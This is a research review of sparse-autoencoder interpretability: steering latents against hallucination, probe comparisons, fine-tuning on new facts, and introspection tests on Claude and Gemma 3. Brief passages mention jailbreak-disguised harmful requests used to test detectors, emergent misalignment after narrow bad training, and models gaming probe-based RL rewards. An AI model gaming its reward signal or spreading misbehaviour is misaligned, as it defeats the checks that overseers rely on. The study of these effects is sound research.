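Steering with a single latent had no measurable effect on refusal calibration, which is how well a model's refusals match the limits of its knowledge. Vicentino then removed the 200 top-ranked latents together, or 0.3 per cent of the dictionary, and compared the effect with that of removing 200 random latents:

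z = (effect of the chosen latents − average effect of random sets) ÷ standard deviation across random sets

The effect of removing the chosen latents was 4 to 8 standard deviations from the average effect of removing random ones. For example, if random removals changed a score by 0 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, removing the chosen latents would have changed it by 4 to 8 points. A difference that large almost never occurs by chance. Vicentino contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Al-Qurashi that removed many more latents, where the apparent effect disappeared when compared with random removals.

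An audit of the answers reversed the interpretation. With Claude as the judge, wrong answers to questions about known names rose from 62 to 77 per cent, and right answers fell from 8 per cent to none.

The replies that were neither right nor wrong must have fallen from 30 to 23 per cent. If these were refusals, Qwen attempted 70 per cent of the questions before the removal and 77 per cent afterwards, when none of its answers were correct. A score that counts only refusals would still improve, because a model should answer questions about names it knows.

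A random control tests whether the chosen latents have a larger effect than others, but not whether that effect is good. An intervention that destroys factual recall would also have a larger effect than random removals, by many standard deviations. To claim better calibration, a researcher has to count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for both known and unknown names.

Beating a random control may also be easier than it sounds, because removing an inactive latent changes nothing and most random latents are inactive on any given token. If 200 latents are 0.3 per cent of the dictionary, it has about 67,000 in total. If 100 of those are active on a typical token, a random set of 200 will include an active latent on only about three tokens in ten, whereas the chosen latents are likely to be active on names. A stricter control would draw random latents from those active on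 the same prompts.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues used this stricter control in Gemma 3 and found a much smaller effect. They steered each latent at one, two and four times the standard deviation of its activation. If a latent influences an answer in a simple way, stronger steering should move the answer's score further. This happened for 51.8 per cent of the selected cases and 46.6 per cent of the random active ones.

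Vicentino concludes that the 200 latents identify a "hallucination-induction circuit". The audit supports the weaker claim that Qwen needs at least some of these latents to answer correctly. Removing latents active on famous names may simply remove facts about those names, after which the model guesses. Testing the same removal on arithmetic or reading questions would help distinguish a specific effect on hallucination from general damage.

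### A baseline of 8 per cent

Without any intervention, Qwen answered only 8 per cent of the questions about known names correctly. The Gemma 2 experiment counted a name as known only if the model had got at least two facts about it right, and a similar rule should have produced far more correct answers here. Perhaps the labels reflected how famous the names were, or the questions asked for more obscure facts than the ones used for labelling. The judge may have been too strict. A limit on reply length could also have cut Qwen off before it finished reasoning, a common problem when researchers test reasoning models with settings designed for chat models.

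If "known" meant famous, the AUROC of 0.814 measures how well the latent detects fame, and a model can still be wrong about a famous person most of the time. If the length limit was the cause, many of the answers marked wrong were unfinished.

The low baseline also limits how much harm the audit could detect, since a rate of 8 per cent can fall by only 8 points. Whether that fall could be due to chance depends on the number of answers. The four percentages would fit a sample as small as 13, with one right and eight wrong before the removal, and none right and ten wrong after it. In that case only one right answer would have been lost. With 100 answers, losing all eight right ones would be hard to put down to chance.

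The audit is still enough to reject the claim that the removal improved calibration, because it found no evidence of better answers. To measure how much harm the removal does, a researcher would have to repeat it on names for which Qwen usually answers correctly.

Other studies that intervened on hallucination report less damage. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder used sparse projections to find directions linked to inventing facts about unknown names, and report that steering along them changed the model's behaviour "with minimal disruption". Vicentino's audit suggests checking for disruption in answers about names the model does know.

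In speech recognition, steering with SAE latents has worked better than the simpler method of steering the original activations. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) compares the two on Whisper, an OpenAI model that sometimes transcribes words from recordings containing no speech. Steering with SAE latents reduced these hallucinations more in both sizes of Whisper and on every set of recordings without speech. But this is an easier problem than answering factual questions. The correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, so suppressing the false words is enough, whereas a question about a person's birthplace needs either a fact or a refusal.

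### Probes under difficult conditions

Vicentino's detection result agrees with larger studies. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary ones in conditions where they expected SAEs to help: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less able to learn accidental patterns than one that can use the full activation.

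SAE probes won on some datasets, but with many datasets and methods, some wins will occur by luck. The team therefore compared a toolkit of ordinary methods with one that also included SAE probes, to see whether adding them improved the results. They could not design a combination that consistently did better with SAEs. A forum post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes the results as substantially more negative than the team's earlier ones and says that a lower reconstruction error may not make an SAE more useful.

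The Google DeepMind team that built Gemma Scope reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect harmful requests in the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. They also put some alarming text in harmless requests, such as asking only how many words it contained. The final test used datasets, jailbreaks and harmless framings that were not in the training data.

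Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new material. A single latent could not fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together fit them and also worked on similar new examples, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The failure is partly explained by information lost in the SAE's reconstruction. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstruction, so that it could use all the latents at once, it still did significantly worse on the new material than a probe on the original activations. Choosing better latents could not have recovered the lost information. A signal for missing knowledge could be lost in the same way.

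Smith and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Gemma may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the SAE worked correctly and the linear probe found a useful mixture of many concepts. Alternatively, Gemma may represent the concept, but the SAE failed to learn it. They also note that they had used SAEs to find and remove spurious differences in their data, such as prompts ending in brackets, which probably helped the linear probes. They still gave SAE research a lower priority, citing the shortage of successes across the field as well as their own experiment.

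### AxBench and the reply to it

These comparisons concern detection. For steering, the main comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Stanford. It covers 500 concepts at each of four places in Gemma 2 chat models, two in the 2B model and two in the 9B. The concepts are labels that an automated system gave to Gemma Scope latents. A steering method must make the model include a concept in its reply to an unrelated instruction.

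A language model scores each reply from 0 to 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A method therefore can't win with replies that are full of the concept but don't respond to the user.

The supervised methods could learn from 144 examples per concept, half of them containing it. Among these methods, LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and ReFT-r1, which the team introduced, learns one direction for detection and steering together. The basic SAE method used the latent that already carried the label. A variant used the labelled examples to choose the latent that best detected the concept. The averages were:

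| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen from examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The lowest overall score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83 per cent of replies steered with the labelled latents failed completely on at least one of the three criteria. In detection, the labels caused much of the poor performance, since choosing latents from examples raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting how often each word appears in a text did almost as well without using Gemma's activations, so the detection test may measure sensitivity to vocabulary more than to abstract concepts.

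The linear probe was nearly the best detector but steered worse than the SAE, so detecting well and steering badly is not specific to SAE latents. The same pattern appeared in Gemma's familiarity signals, where the directions that detected unknown names were different from those that controlled refusals.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* reports an SAE steering score nearly three times AxBench's after discarding latents that have little effect on the model's output. At the later layer of Gemma 2 9B, the remaining latents beat every other method that works on activations, and at the earlier layer they reached 91 per cent of the best such method's score. Discarding latents accounts for only part of the improvement, because the SAEs scored higher than in AxBench even before filtering.

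Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied directly in *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced the automated labels with users' tags for posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on a post about sport. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the tag could be predicted from the share of a post's words that activated the latent. They dropped latents with little influence on the output, kept up to 50 of the best remaining pairs per forum, and used those to steer Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, the SAE latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA, though prompting was still better. The method also worked at a second layer that they had not used for tuning, and it did almost as well without the filter for influence on the output.

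The comparison favours the SAEs in one way, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the latents that best matched a tag, while AxBench had sampled concepts from across the dictionary. Their labels were also simpler, and prompting scores rose as well. They have shown that some latents steer well when the label is right, which AxBench had put in doubt, but not that a dictionary will contain a good latent for whatever concept a researcher needs. This matters for reducing hallucination, since a researcher with that goal cannot switch to another concept that has a better latent.

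Jørgensen and Hansen also think prompting is a hard baseline to match, because developers train chat models to follow prompts. They describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking labels than for running a product. But prompting may not have the same advantage in reducing hallucination. A model can easily write about baseball when asked, but DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays after being told to answer only if it knew.

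### Readable latents and useful ones

Researchers often assume that more interpretable SAEs are also better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, using 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict a latent's activity from its description, and they measured steering with AxBench's scores.

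They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. For every pair of SAEs, one checks whether the more interpretable one also steers better:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) ÷ all pairs

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Wang and colleagues found 0.298, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of the 4,005 pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

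The link between interpretability and steering was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries, with a tau of 0.54 at about 50 active latents per token. At about 520 active latents, tau was −0.22, but that group had only 15 SAEs, so the negative value could be due to chance. The team then chose latents by how much amplifying them changed the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by 53 per cent over the selection rule in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, and the link with interpretability fell to about zero.

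Based on these figures, a high interpretability score is poor evidence that a dictionary will help to control a model. But the figures compare whole dictionaries, using a sample of 100 latents from each for steering, so a clear label may still help in choosing between two latents in the same dictionary.

Effective steering directions also tend not to match the latents for the concepts they are meant to produce. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla split steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE latents for Gemma 2 2B. The latent for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time. Some of the latents' labels may be wrong, but a vector may also be able to make a model write about a subject without activating the model's usual representation of it.

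### Finding properties nobody labelled

Supporters of SAEs respond to all of these comparisons by pointing out that a probe needs labelled examples of a property someone has already thought of, while an SAE first produces a list of candidates that researchers can search for surprises. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods only work when the concept is known in advance. Despite their negative results, Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious failures.

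Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, describe a method that uses sparse autoencoder latents to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. The method first compares the model before and after the training and picks out the latents whose activity has changed most. It then steers with each of these latents while the model writes many replies, and another model grades the replies for the unwanted behaviour. Researchers do not have to guess which property has changed, and the steering tests whether each latent affects the unwanted behaviour.

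In a smaller case from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen model replied partly in Chinese to an English prompt. The team ranked latents by their activation on the faulty reply and found a highly active one for the Chinese language. A researcher could have guessed that language was the relevant property by reading the reply, so the SAE's advantage was small.

The "unknown" latent that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2B is a better example for hallucination. They were looking for a predictor of wrong answers, but the latent also activates on news reports of undisclosed facts, which few people would have thought to train a predictor on. That connection suggested a hypothesis about what the latent represents, which an error rate alone would not have done.

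But supporters still need to show that SAEs discover more than simpler methods would. A researcher could run a linear probe over the same news reports and read the highest-scoring passages. Kantamneni and colleagues made this kind of comparison on two tasks where SAEs had looked promising, finding spurious correlations and identifying poor-quality datasets, and got similar results without SAEs. Discovery is the strongest argument for SAEs, but the evidence for it is mostly individual examples, few of which include such a comparison.

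### Training the model to decline

Researchers studying hallucination already know which property they are looking for and can label it by testing what a model gets right, so they can use more direct methods. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) applies a linear probe to one model as it reads another model's text, to detect statements that the source material does not support. The probe beat other detectors by 5 to 27 points, and steering along its direction changed how often the model hallucinated.

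Steering has to run every time the model answers. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) instead builds the effect of steering into the model by training one part of a single layer. The trained model then declines questions it can't answer, without any steering. CASAL starts from the same finding as the Gemma 2 experiment, that a model's activations separate what it knows from what it doesn't.

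This reduced hallucination by about 30 to 40 per cent on several sets of short factual questions. CASAL needed about a thirtieth of the computing power and a twentieth of the data of strong LoRA-based alternatives, and it also worked on new kinds of question and on models that process images. A model can always hallucinate less by declining more questions, so the reduction has to be weighed against the correct answers lost. Yang and colleagues report that their models still answer the questions they know, which the intervention in Qwen failed to achieve.

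Another approach uses internal signals as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has used probes in this way to reduce hallucination. A probe can score a reply during training with little compute, without a person or a larger model checking each fact.

Vicentino has tried the same idea with SAE latents. In the forum post *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl*, the reward comes from latent activations at every token of the reply. The project used a dictionary of 40,960 latents for Qwen3.5-4B. Its first rule was to check that the latents predicted correct answers on new data before starting any training.

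That check is necessary, but it may stop being valid during training. Before training, a latent can predict correct answers because its activity and the model's accuracy both depend on how familiar the subject is. Once training rewards the activity of a latent, or the output of a probe, the model can raise its score by changing that signal without improving its answers. Developers therefore need to keep checking answers by other means during training, and to include questions on which a confident, familiar-sounding answer is wrong.

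## Fine-tuning on new facts: features linked to added hallucination

Training can teach a model to decline questions it can't answer, but it can also make the model hallucinate more. Developers often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. If the examples include facts the model did not learn in pretraining, it may start giving wrong answers about facts it did learn. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) looked for SAE latents linked to this loss of accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Steering with a single latent recovered between a fifth and two fifths of the loss.

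### How learning new facts harms old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in Google's PaLM 2. They took questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset based on Wikidata facts, and collected 170 answers to each from the model. A fact counted as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside those sets.

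PaLM learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the harm appeared as it learned them. A simple formula fitted the results closely:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples that PaLM had learned so far, as fractions of the whole training set. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, because PaLM had learned few of the unknown facts by then. When the team trained it fully on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 55.8 per cent of questions about its best-known facts, compared with 95.6 per cent when they stopped early. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training set.

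Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" reduced the harm. When half the facts in the training set were unknown and training was stopped early, this change cut wrong answers from 57 to 22 per cent of all test questions. Right answers also fell, from 43 to 36 per cent.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence against the explanation that unknown facts teach a model to answer without any basis. In the experiment, a small Qwen model learned which countries invented places were in. After it learned a million places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", its accuracy on real facts fell by 39 points. When the names were random codes, accuracy fell by at most 4 points, although the model learned the new facts just as completely. A general habit of guessing should have lowered accuracy by a similar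 amount in both cases.

Kaplan and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap between the activations for new and old names. In their simplified account, learning a new fact changes the score of an answer to an old question by:

change in score = (effect on that answer) × (k_new · k_old)

Here k_new and k_old are the activations for the two names. If they point in similar directions, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece.

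Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that training on unknown facts reduced a Qwen model's attention to the name in a question. Adding a few known facts late in training restored this attention and substantially reduced hallucinations.

### Forty-two versions of each model

To find latents linked to the added hallucination, Dimakopoulos and colleagues used EntityQuestions and Gekhman's test for unknown facts. For each model, they built seven equal-sized training sets with 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent unknown facts. They trained the model on each set for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 passes through the data, and once more with early stopping, which gave 42 versions of each model. Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and it fell more steeply with longer training. The models had not been trained to decline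 questions, so the team counted every answer that did not match the correct one as a hallucination.

The team used an existing dictionary for one middle layer of each model. The Llama dictionary (from Llama Scope) and the Gemma dictionary (from Gemma Scope) each had 32,768 latents, and the Mistral dictionary had 65,536. The team used the same dictionary for all 42 versions of a model, which let them follow each latent from one version to the next.

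### Selecting latents that rise or fall steadily

The selection method, also called MoRFI, works as follows:

1. Run every version of the model on the same questions and record each latent's average activation.
2. Average the results over the six lengths of training. This leaves seven values for each latent, one for each share of unknown facts.
3. Test whether the values tend to rise or fall with that share, and keep the latents that pass two statistical tests.
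4. From these, take up to 1,000 rising and 1,000 falling latents with the largest change between 0 and 100 per cent.
5. Repeat the selection on 1,000 random resamples of the questions, and keep only latents that appear every time.

The first test in step 3 is Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the seven values from lowest to highest and compares each rank with the position of its training set:

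ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₇²) ÷ 336

Each d is the difference between the two ranks, and ρ is 1 when every value is higher than the one before. The second test, Mann–Kendall, uses Kendall's tau. To reach the usual significance level, at least 18 of the 21 pairs of values must change in the same direction.

Two latents with invented values show why this is stricter than comparing two models:

| Unknown facts | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% | ρ |
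|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Latent B | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.6 | −0.07 |

Latent B rises by 1.6 from the first model to the last, while latent A rises by 1.0, so comparing only those two models would favour latent B. MoRFI rejects latent B because its values jump up and down.

MoRFI kept between 160 and 713 latents in each direction for each model. A simpler method ranks latents by the difference between the first and last models. If it had selected the same number of latents, it would have included only 18 to 41 per cent of those MoRFI kept. The team steered with 480 latents that the simpler method ranked near the top but MoRFI had rejected, and only 108 improved accuracy at all.

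The resampling varies the questions but keeps the same fine-tuned models, so it does not rule out chance differences between training runs. If the seven values were in random order, about 3 per cent of latents, or nearly 1,000 in a dictionary of 32,768, would still pass both tests. The evidence that the selected latents matter therefore comes mainly from steering.

### How much accuracy came back

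The team steered the worst version of each model, which had trained on unknown facts alone for 50 passes. They tried adding and subtracting each candidate's direction at a fixed strength, then tuned the strength for the 40 best. Raising a latent that had fallen, or lowering one that had risen, reverses the change linked to unknown facts. Pushing a latent further the way it had already moved extends that change. The table gives the best accuracy from each:

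| Model | Trained on known facts | Trained on unknown facts | Best latent, change reversed | Best latent, change extended | Largest share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 21.7% | 23.8% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% | 21.3% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.8% | 21.9% | 38% |

The gap between the first two columns probably overstates the damage from unknown facts, because training on known facts also improves accuracy. In the formula for PaLM, replacing every known fact with an unknown one lowers accuracy by 15.6 points, of which 7.3 come from no longer training on known facts.

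The gains mostly held up on new questions. Averaged over the four main latents for each model, steering raised accuracy by 21 per cent relative to the unsteered level, compared with 23 per cent on the questions used for tuning. Gemma's average gain shrank the most, from 14.5 to 10.4 per cent.

As a control, the team steered with ten latents per model whose activity had hardly changed across the training sets. In Llama, most of these lowered accuracy. However, MoRFI's latents were the best of hundreds of candidates, so the search had many more chances to find latents that did well. A fairer control would apply the same search to an equally large random set. The comparison with the 480 rejected latents has a similar weakness, because the team searched only 40 at a time.

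### Were the facts still stored?

Steering adds the same direction to the activations for every question, so it cannot supply thousands of separate answers. If it restores a wide range of facts, the model must still have stored them. The version trained on known facts had also correctly answered 72 to 87 per cent of the questions that the model newly got right when steered with each main latent. For Llama, this figure would be at most 41 per cent if steering had corrected a random selection of the questions the model had got wrong. A table caption in *MoRFI* describes the 72 to 87 per cent as the share of lost accuracy restored, but the paper's formula measures only this overlap.

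The agreement could have a simpler cause if steering raised accuracy by making common answers more likely, without improving Llama's recall of facts about the particular name. Many of the recovered answers were countries or capitals, and there are few plausible countries. For one Llama latent, questions about the country where something was created made up more than half of the new right answers. Measuring the gains separately for common and rare answers would test this explanation.

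In Llama and Mistral, the best result in the table came from lowering a latent that had already fallen, which extends the change instead of reversing it. The steering was also 1.9 to 4.1 times as large as the average difference in activations between the versions trained on known and unknown facts. Dimakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the steering did not return the models to their earlier state, and that the latents may not be the mechanism of forgetting. They conclude that part of the forgetting reflects "disrupted access rather than erasure".

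*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) makes that conclusion plausible. It describes cases where continuing the same fine-tuning brought old facts back without showing them to the model again. It distinguishes losing access to all the old facts together from a slower erosion of each one. In a pretrained model, the old facts stayed inaccessible when the new names gave clues to the new answers, because the change that blocked access to the old facts kept helping with the new ones.

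Steering did not recover all of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning could have erased some facts, or the model could still store them in a form that steering along any single direction cannot recover. Calderon and colleagues' test for encoded facts would check this more directly. If the fine-tuned model could complete the original passage but not answer the question, it would still have the fact.

### An old dictionary for a changed model

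A dictionary made before fine-tuning has no latent for anything that fine-tuning adds. But existing latents can remain useful. For example, latents from Gemma's base model controlled refusals in its chat model. The changes in *MoRFI* also seem moderate. Judging by the steering measurements, the average activations of the models trained on known facts and those trained on unknown facts differed by just under a fifth of a typical activation's length.

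How well a dictionary fits an altered model depends on the kind of change as well as its size. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied a Gemma Scope dictionary to versions of Gemma 2 2B with 30 per cent of their weights removed. Unexplained variance rose from 26.7 to 28.3 per cent with one method of choosing which weights to remove, and to 36.9 per cent with another. Fine-tuning may affect the fit differently, but the same measurement on all 42 fine-tuned versions would show whether the fit worsens as the share of unknown facts rises. If it does, some of the trends could come from the dictionary's errors.

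Training a new dictionary on the fine-tuned model is not always better. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error, but those for base models were far better at detecting AI-written text. The steering results depend less on how well the dictionary fits the fine-tuned model, because steering tests a direction's effect on the model whether or not its label is still accurate.

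### Confabulation directions from a purpose-built dataset

Ardoin and colleagues found their confabulation directions without a dictionary or any fine-tuning. They wrote 1,510 questions in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports and legal matters. Each category mixed real names with invented ones, which the team checked with a search engine.

The researchers recorded activations in layer 14 of the chat version of Llama 3 8B, at the last token before its reply. They then reduced these activations to a few components using sparse principal component analysis, which uses only some of the coordinates. They computed the steering direction from the difference between the averages for real and invented names along these components.

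A classifier based on celebrity questions separated real from invented names in the other categories with 91.5 to 99 per cent accuracy. A classifier based on medical questions did little better than chance in the other categories. Accuracy was also close to chance when the training questions asked only for the last letter of a celebrity's name. The celebrity direction therefore seems to reflect whether the model has the knowledge needed to answer a question, rather than familiarity with the name alone.

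Steering with the celebrity direction reduced invented answers in every category, and moderate steering seemed to leave answers about real names largely unaffected. But the language model that judged the replies checked whether they contained information, not whether the information was correct, so it could have missed the kind of harm that Vicentino's audit found in Qwen.

The two studies address different faults. A model that has lost access to a fact should recover it, while a model asked about an invented disease should say it knows of no such disease. Steering the fine-tuned Llama with a confabulation direction would show whether the faults share a cause.

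In both studies, a more selective direction worked better than the full average difference between two groups. Subtracting the full shift linked to unknown facts improved accuracy in all three models in *MoRFI*, but most of the best single latents improved it more. In Llama 3, Ardoin and colleagues' sparse direction reduced invented answers while producing less incoherent text than the plain difference of averages.

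## Gemma 3: how the model detects a concept planted in its activations

A model may carry information about what it knows without being able to report it. To test whether Claude models can report their internal states, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed a state and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. Anthropic first published the experiment in 2025. Later work traced the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google.

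### Concept injection in Claude

The method, called concept injection, combines steering with a question about the model's own state. To get a direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added the bread direction to the residual stream throughout this question and the reply. The prompt was the same with and without an injection, so at the start of the reply the model could detect the injection only from its activations.

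Lindsey set four conditions for calling a model's answer about its internal state introspection. The answer must be accurate, and it must depend on the state, so that a different state would lead to a different answer. The state must also influence the answer inside the model, not through text the model has already written. A model fails this condition if it infers that someone planted the idea of bread because it keeps writing about bread. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in this state. If researchers stimulate "love" and ask a model what it is thinking about, it may write "I am thinking about" and then "love" only because the stimulation made that the most likely word, which would not meet this condition.

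This last shortcut is harder when the question is whether there is an injected thought at all, because pushing the model towards "bread" does not obviously push it towards "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that the experiment gives only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. A trial counted as a success if the reply was coherent, reported a thought before mentioning the concept, and named that concept correctly. None of the commercial Claude models produced a false positive in 100 trials without an injection.

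Weak injections often had no effect on the answer, and strong ones could dominate the reply. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey warns that "failures of introspection remain the norm", and that apart from detecting and naming the concept, a model may invent everything in its reply, including any claim about how the thought felt.

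### Five hundred concepts in Gemma 3 27B

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of Gemma's 62 layers, with 100 trials for each. They scored detection separately from naming. Naming is less surprising, because injecting "bread" late in the model can make it write "bread" whether or not it has detected the injection. To measure naming alone, they began Gemma's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and let it name the concept.

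Gemma detected 38 per cent of the injections on average. It detected 55 concepts at least 90 per cent of the time and never detected 63 others. Garlic and thunderstorms were among the easiest to detect, while it always missed irony, silk and mirrors. Opus 4.1, by contrast, did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". When Gemma reported a thought, it named the right concept roughly half to two thirds of the time.

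Gemma gave no false alarms in the standard setup. There were still none when the prompt said that injections were rare, or invited Gemma to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. False alarms did appear when the prompt didn't mention injections, or described them as being on the tip of the model's tongue. The standard prompt also numbers its trials, and the zero rate covers only the numbers 1 to 10. Calling a trial "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report apples. The lack of false alarms in the standard setup therefore doesn't guarantee that Gemma's reports are trustworthy under other prompts.

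### Preference training and a reliable "no"

The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought in 42 per cent of trials without an injection and in 40 to 42 per cent of trials with one at ordinary strengths, so its claims could not be used to tell the two kinds of trial apart.

To find the stage of training that changes this, Macar and colleagues turned to OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish versions from each stage. After pretraining, OLMo goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example replies. Next comes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected:

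loss = −log σ(β(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the preferred reply has become since training began, and r₂ is the same for the rejected reply. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sensitive the loss is to r₁ and r₂. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

The version after supervised fine-tuning still said "yes" indiscriminately. DPO was the first stage at which false alarms fell to about zero while some detection remained. The team then trained the supervised version on 5,000 pairs in several ways, to see which ingredient mattered:

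| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| A different loss that also compares the two replies | +14.3 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Imitating the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

A negative score means that the model answered "yes" more often without an injection than with one. This may be partly because injections can garble replies, which the judge counted as failures to detect the injection. The benefit seems to come from comparing a better reply with a worse one, since training the model to imitate the same preferred replies did not help. The subject of the replies hardly mattered, and pairs from multilingual data alone worked as well as the full mixture.

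The evidence for Gemma itself is weaker. DPO on the base model gave a score of at most +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's chat model, so other parts of Google's training must contribute.

Preference training may teach a model to say "no" reliably rather than give it the information it needs to notice an injection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which one they had altered. The base model, which had no post-training, chose correctly 89.6 per cent of the time when the disturbance was at layer 0, compared with 11.1 per cent by chance. Its accuracy was only 37.7 per cent when the disturbance was at layer 6, so a low score at one layer doesn't show that a model lacks the ability.

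A linear probe could find the altered sentence much earlier in training than the model could. After 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's answers were still at chance. Even with random weights, before any training, the probe reached 37.2 per cent. Attention carries traces of a disturbance to later tokens whether or not the model has learned anything. Rubin and colleagues point out that choosing a sentence is a different task from saying whether anything happened, so their result doesn't contradict the finding about DPO. It does suggest that the information is available long before the model can report it.

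### Testing for a simple push towards "yes"

To test whether an injected direction just makes "yes" more likely, whatever the question, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no. The injections did not make it answer yes more often.

Macar and colleagues tested a more specific version, in which a single direction decides whether Gemma says "yes". They divided the concepts into those Gemma detected fairly often and those it detected rarely, and took the difference between the two groups' average directions. If d is that difference, scaled to length one, each concept's direction v splits into two parts:

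v = (v·d)d + remainder

Exchanging either part between the two groups changed their detection rates. When well-detected concepts took the first part from a poorly detected concept, detection fell from 66 to 39 per cent, and when they took the remainder, it fell to 44 per cent. For poorly detected concepts, either exchange raised detection from 9 per cent to about a third. If only d mattered, exchanging the first part would have swapped the two groups' detection rates, and exchanging the remainder would have had no effect.

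The team also injected the difference between two concepts in both orders, such as bread minus justice and justice minus bread. These point in opposite directions, so if one pushes towards "yes" along a single direction, the other must push away. Yet among pairs of well-detected concepts, Gemma reported a thought for both orders 23 per cent of the time.

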